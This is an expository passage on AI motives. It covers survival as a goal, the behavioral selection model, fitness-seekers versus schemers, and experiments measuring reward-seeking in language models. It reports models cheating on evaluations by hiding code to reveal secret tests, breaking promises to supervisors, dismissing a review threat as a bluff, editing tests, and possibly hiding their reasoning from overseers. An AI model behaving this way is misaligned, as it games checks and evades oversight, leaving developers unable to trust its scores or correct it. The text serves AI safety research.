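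These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose reward features they expected to help. A blind search over a wider range of features might have found something else. But the experiments only need to provide counterexamples, and they do that clearly because everything in them is visible. Larger systems will be harder to interpret. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that trying every possible reward doesn't scale, and that Sorg and colleagues had already developed an algorithm to improve a reward gradually. If an algorithm adjusts the reward, the designer may know the agent's score exactly but have only a rough idea of what the agent finds rewarding.

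### Is survival the only real goal?

Self-perpetuation might seem a safe aim to attribute to every agent that has survived selection. Freestone argues that it is the only final goal, and that all others are means to it. This reverses the idea, which Boudry questions, that intelligent systems will try to survive in order to achieve their goals. On Freestone's account, an AI system that manages someone's diary does so because managing diaries helps it persist. Anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, which he admits is a tautology but finds hard to deny.

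Selection tends to leave durable agents behind, but this doesn't show that they are trying to survive. Most of the medieval buildings still standing are made of stone because wooden ones burned or rotted, and stone buildings have no aims. An agent may likewise last because it seeks safety, but it may also last without representing survival at all, because it happens to be strong or because somebody repairs it.

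Freestone also argues that survival comes first because an agent has to exist before it can do anything else. But survival can be necessary for an agent's purpose without being that purpose. A chess player can't win unless the board stays on the table, but that doesn't mean she plays to keep it there.

His best example shows how little the agent needs to represent. Some glowing bacteria live inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid and feed on sugar it provides. Their light hides the squid's outline from predators below. Each bacterium constantly releases a small amount of a signalling molecule. In open water the molecule drifts away, but inside the squid it builds up until it switches on the gene for making light. This keeps the bacteria from glowing in the wrong place. But the switch responds to the molecule's concentration, so if we poured enough into a tank of free-floating bacteria, we should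 expect them to light up, even though glowing there did nothing for their survival.

Freestone would accept much of this. He thinks all goals are partly illusory, and says that survival isn't strictly a goal either. His claim is therefore about what lasts, and we can't use it to predict what a particular AI system will do when someone tries to switch it off. He describes a powerful system that destroys humanity and then shuts down because it had no drive to continue. Such a system would have been pursuing something other than its own survival.

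It is also unclear whose survival he means. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but selection favours stinging because it protects the relatives that carry her genes. The program that shuts down after copying itself to a free server is similar. If he means the survival of the lineage, an agent can contribute to it by dying, so we can't infer that the agent wants to live.

Freestone suggests that people are safe as long as an AI system's tasks have no connection to its own survival and reproduction. This condition is almost impossible to meet, because owners generally keep systems that do their tasks well and replace those that don't. But the owners' decisions create this connection, and it needn't be part of the system's aims. Selection could produce a fitness-seeker, a model that wants the things that cause it to be selected, or it could produce a model that simply likes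 tidy diaries.

To tell whether an agent aims to survive or only follows a rule that keeps it running, we have to look at how it responds when its usual means stop working. Suppose a weeding robot drives to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20%, and one day the shed that holds the charger is on fire. If the robot has only a rule about batteries, it will drive into the flames. If it waits outside, looks for another charger, and also avoids floods and thieves that it has never met before, survival is a much better description of its aim. Its sales record would be the same in either case until the fire.

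## Predicting the motives of trained models from what training selects

The fire in the charging shed shows whether a robot aims to survive or only follows a rule about its battery. Developers of language models would prefer to know a model's motives before a dangerous situation reveals them. One approach is to work out which motives its training would have favoured. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a framework for this called the behavioral selection model. It treats the cognitive patterns in a model, such as a habit of checking its work or a desire to please the user, as competing for influence over what the model does.

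In this section, a cognitive pattern's fitness is how much its behaviour in training helps it influence the model that people eventually use. This is a form of reproductive fitness, measured by influence instead of copies.

### From behaviour to influence

In each round of training, cognitive patterns lead the model to act, the action earns some reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely. This usually strengthens the patterns that produced those actions, even though the algorithm doesn't inspect the patterns themselves. So the patterns that still influence the model after many rounds are mostly those whose actions earned reward. The company then tests the model and decides whether to deploy it, which is a further stage of selection.

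Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and the training environment checks the function with five tests. The consequences of its code form a chain:

code → passed tests → reward → influence in the trained model → influence in deployment → long-term power

The code can pass the five tests by sorting any list or by containing the right answers to them. Passing earns reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern that led the agent to write that code. If the company deploys the model, the pattern affects the model's work for customers, which could eventually bring the model money, computing power or control over other systems. But if a reviewer notices the copied answers, the company may retrain the model, and the pattern then loses its influence even though it earned the reward.

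### Three motives behind the same behaviour

A cognitive pattern could aim at any link in this chain. If copying the five answers is the surest way to get the reward and no reviewer is looking, three different kinds of motive would lead the agent to copy them.

| Motive | What it aims at | Why the agent copies the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward | It expects the copied answers to earn reward |
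| Schemer | Something that influence in deployment makes possible, such as long-term power | With a low reward, training might change it before it can act |
| Mixture of narrower drives | Things that usually come before reward, such as passed tests or a pleased user | It wants the tests to pass |

All three are equally fit here because they produce the same code. Bayes' theorem shows why a high reward can't tell us which one we have:

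$$P(\text{motive}\mid\text{high reward}) \propto P(\text{high reward}\mid\text{motive})\,P(\text{motive})$$

If every motive is equally likely to earn a high reward, seeing a model earn one shouldn't change how probable we think each motive is. For example, if we start by giving narrower drives a 70% chance, fitness-seeking 20% and scheming 10%, we should keep those estimates even after a thousand perfect scores.

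The probabilities we assign to a model's possible motives should change when we see it in a situation where those motives lead to different actions. For example, the company could offer the model maximum reward for openly wrecking its own test server. Suppose 80% of fitness-seekers would accept, along with 40% of models with narrower drives and 5% of schemers. If the model accepts, the probability of fitness-seeking rises from 20% to 36% and that of scheming falls from 10% to about 1%. Narrower drives are still the most likely explanation, at 63%, because they started at 70%.

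To predict a trained model's motive, we need to know how plausible that motive was before training, how easily training could produce it, and what the model does in situations where different motives would lead to different actions. Good character before that training may not determine which motives the model ends up with. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught models a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations, but the models still learned to game them when later coding tasks rewarded it.

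In practice, the three motives won't be exactly equal in fitness. A schemer spends some effort thinking about the distant future, and narrower drives can produce the wrong behavior on an unfamiliar task. Selection can act on these differences, but they may be too small to decide the outcome.

### When cheating changes the score

A high score can mislead us about a model's ability as well as its motives. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted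 source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discards them | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

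All three estimates are for the same model, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A company that chose between models by their raw scores would be selecting for cheating as well as skill.

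The cheating doesn't identify the motive either. A fitness-seeker or a schemer might cheat for the score, and a model with a narrow urge to finish tasks might cheat to finish them. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026, distinguishes several things that a fitness-seeker could want. Training consists of episodes, each of which is a set of actions that share a reward. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, this depends on the action's return:

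$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A deployment influence seeker wants to affect what the model does in deployment, even if this costs it reward.

To see how they differ, suppose an agent gets points after each step of a two-step task and has three possible plans. The numbers are invented, and the agent knows all of them.

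| Plan | Points for step 1 | Points for step 2 | Total | Chance of deployment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rush the first step | 6 | 1 | 7 | 50% |
| Break into the scoring program | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0% |
| Work carefully | 3 | 5 | 8 | 90% |

A reward-on-the-episode seeker breaks into the scoring program for the 13 points, even though the company will then withdraw the model. A deployment influence seeker works carefully. If γ is close to zero, a return-on-the-action seeker rushes, because only the six points for the first step matter to it. (If γ is above 0.25, it breaks in too.)

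Ordinary training might never reveal whether a model seeks reward on the episode or return on the action. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case both kinds of model behave identically.

A reward-seeker could also seek reward beyond its own episode. Developers can train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in the previous one. A model that seeks only its current reward will confess if confessing is rewarded. A model that seeks reward for every copy with the same weights might keep quiet so that the developers don't discover how it cheated and block that method.

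Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. Both have a single aim that applies to every task, but a schemer must also be ready to stop seeking reward when doing so no longer serves its distant goal. During training, seeking reward always serves that goal, so the schemer never uses the reasoning that would lead it to stop. That reasoning could therefore disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. The argument doesn't favour every fitness-seeker, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because a deployment influence seeker's readiness to give up reward might also go unused in training.

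Developers' tests may favour motives that are harder to see. In an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its training inside an isolated system, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept even if it expects to be retrained afterwards. If the developers retrain every model that accepts until they get one that refuses, that model may be well behaved, or it may be an influence seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offer. METR has a similar concern about cheating. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, and it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour.

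Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in several ways. Many of them want things that people can easily provide, they are easier to notice at first, and they have little reason to help one another. For example, one reward-seeking instance would readily report another for cheating if rewarded for it. These differences are smallest for deployment influence seekers, which might cover up other instances' misbehaviour to keep the model in service.

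### When training would produce a reward-seeker

A model can earn high reward without ever thinking about reward, just as the bird that feeds when hungry needn't think about offspring. A toy model of reinforcement learning shows when thinking about reward might take over anyway. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on habits learned for that task. The average reward is

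$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,h$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, *s* is the average reward they earn, and *h* is the average reward from habits.

If *s* is higher than *h*, training increases *p*. But training also improves the habits, and if reward-seeking is rare at first, the habits get nearly all the practice. They may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and then reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

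The number of different kinds of task can determine whether reward-seeking or habits win out in training. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts and at first earns 0.2 more than habits do, but this advantage shrinks steadily to zero over 20 rounds of training as the habits improve. Each round adds the remaining advantage to the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With one kind of task, reward-seeking ends up in about 7% of attempts. With three kinds, each trained for its own 20 rounds, habits learned for one are useless for the others, but an increase in reward-seeking on one carries over to all three. Reward-seeking then ends up in about 80% of attempts, and with ten kinds of task, in nearly all of them.

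Simulations of the toy model with many more tasks, some more alike than others, show the same pattern. Reward-seeking needs a greater variety of tasks to win when it is rarer at the start. The result holds if reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as habits do.

These are strong assumptions, and nobody knows the real values of *p*, *s* and *h* in a large training run. The toy model also assumes that habits don't make reward-seeking more effective, and it leaves out the drawbacks of the extra reasoning. Like reward-seeking, arithmetic and careful reading of instructions carry over between tasks, so varied training may favour general abilities without favouring an interest in reward.

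### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can test whether a model is trying to get reward by changing what it believes will earn reward and seeing whether its actions change too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, does this with models that write code. An automatic grader scores a model's answers during training. The researchers train each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy reads that graders prefer a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while the other reads the reverse.

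If *X* is one of the two styles, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } X \text{ if the grader prefers } X - \text{rate of } X \text{ if users prefer } X$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that writes in the same style regardless of what it has read has a gap of zero.

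Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences is important because, in early experiments with only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that cared about users could therefore look like a reward-seeker. Training on invented documents is less simple than putting the preferences in the prompt, but models often recognise the prompt version as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, spotted the conflict and chose the users' style.

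Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

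They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise was the way to finish the job. This time the conflict in the documents was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

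| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The copy that learned the grader rewarded finishing changed little, while the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped breaking its promise. A fixed habit of finishing jobs can't explain this, because it would have produced the same behaviour in both copies.

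The coding-style tests support the same conclusion. Across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during o3's training, while gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed much less. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. But the grader's gap grew unevenly, and the evidence that it grew was mixed in two of the four main sets of tasks.

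Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On short Python tasks, the average gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that behavior.

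These results are the most direct evidence so far that training can make a model pursue reward. But the rise over time comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. If a new model showed no gap, that might only mean the documents hadn't worked.

### One aim or many habits

Even if a model follows the grader in coding tests, that may explain little of its behavior elsewhere. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that earned reward in training and continues when it no longer helps. For example, the essay says that Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, but getting it to stop producing such work is nearly impossible. A model trying to satisfy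 the user, or even to fool them, should adapt when it learns what they dislike.

In a published reply, Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, objects that evidence from many models increasingly contradicts the essay's view. The essay's author answers that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but to a degree that depends on context. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of a model's everyday behaviour is reflex.

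In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. Manual reviews confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. So models rarely mention graders in ordinary use. This could be because they rarely think about graders, or because they don't write those thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals related to grading in Claude Fable 5 that the model didn't put into words. When researchers weakened these signals, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

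A reward-seeker could also be hard to recognise in everyday use. If the grader rewards thorough, honest work and is difficult to fool, doing that work is the easiest way to get a high reward.

It isn't clear that training favors one general aim over many habits. The aim "get reward" is shorter to describe than a thousand habits, but a model acting on it has to work out what each grader rewards. A habit such as editing the failing test requires no such reasoning and works well until the model can no longer edit the test. A model could easily have both, relying on habits in familiar tasks and reasoning about the grader in unfamiliar ones.

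### Reward as an end or a means

The experiments with invented documents can't separate fitness-seekers from schemers, because both change their behaviour when they learn that the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Reading the models' reasoning may not separate them either. OpenAI warns that it may be hard to tell whether a model that metagames is seeking reward for its own sake or for some further purpose.

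*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a simpler test, also on versions of o3. A hint in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn the reward, contrary to the direct instruction. The version from late in training, before safety training, followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It still did so when the researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Even when they told it that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes used the hint anyway, in some cases after deciding that the threat was a bluff.

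A comment published with the post argues that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would do this, since a schemer or a deployment influence seeker wouldn't expose itself for one small reward. One of the researchers replies, "we can't tell what it is". At this stage, training had put little pressure on the model to look well behaved, so it had no clear reason to think that following the hint would have any downside. It might also have judged, correctly, that OpenAI would deploy it anyway. A schemer that did well by always chasing reward might also come to do so without considering its long-term goal each time.

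An honest test should distinguish these possibilities, but only if the model believes the offer. Almost any mention of reward led this version of o3 to reason at length about the environment's real purpose, and the researchers could interpret that reasoning as evidence of nearly any motive.

Safety training can make the reasoning even less informative. OpenAI ran a test in which o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts late in the earlier training to 2.7% in the released model, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have better motives, or it may have learned not to write its thoughts down. In another test, where a high score could lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and bad behaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

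### Motives that change after training

The behavioral selection model predicts which patterns will have influence at the end of training, but that influence may not last, for example because of reflection. A reward-seeker that works for months on a project nobody is grading may ask what "reward" means there and settle on a different aim. People also change their aims after thinking about them or living in a new culture, and much of what they want can't be explained by selection on their ancestors. Mallen now thinks reflection, which the original framework leaves out, might be the main influence on AI motives.

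Redwood Research is also concerned that memory and continual learning could let an ambitious long-term goal spread from one instance to others. An instance might adopt such a goal by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. It would then have a strong reason to pass the goal on, through shared notes or further training. Fitness-seekers may be especially vulnerable, because an agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to protect that motive in future instances.

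This would also be selection, but for different abilities. Like a line of escaped agents that copy themselves, the goal can keep spreading if each instance that adopts it passes it on to more than one other on average, even if the goal never earned extra reward in training. Its spread now depends on how persuasive an instance's notes are, which training may never have tested. Developers would therefore need to test motives in both the newly trained model and instances that have been working and sharing notes for months.
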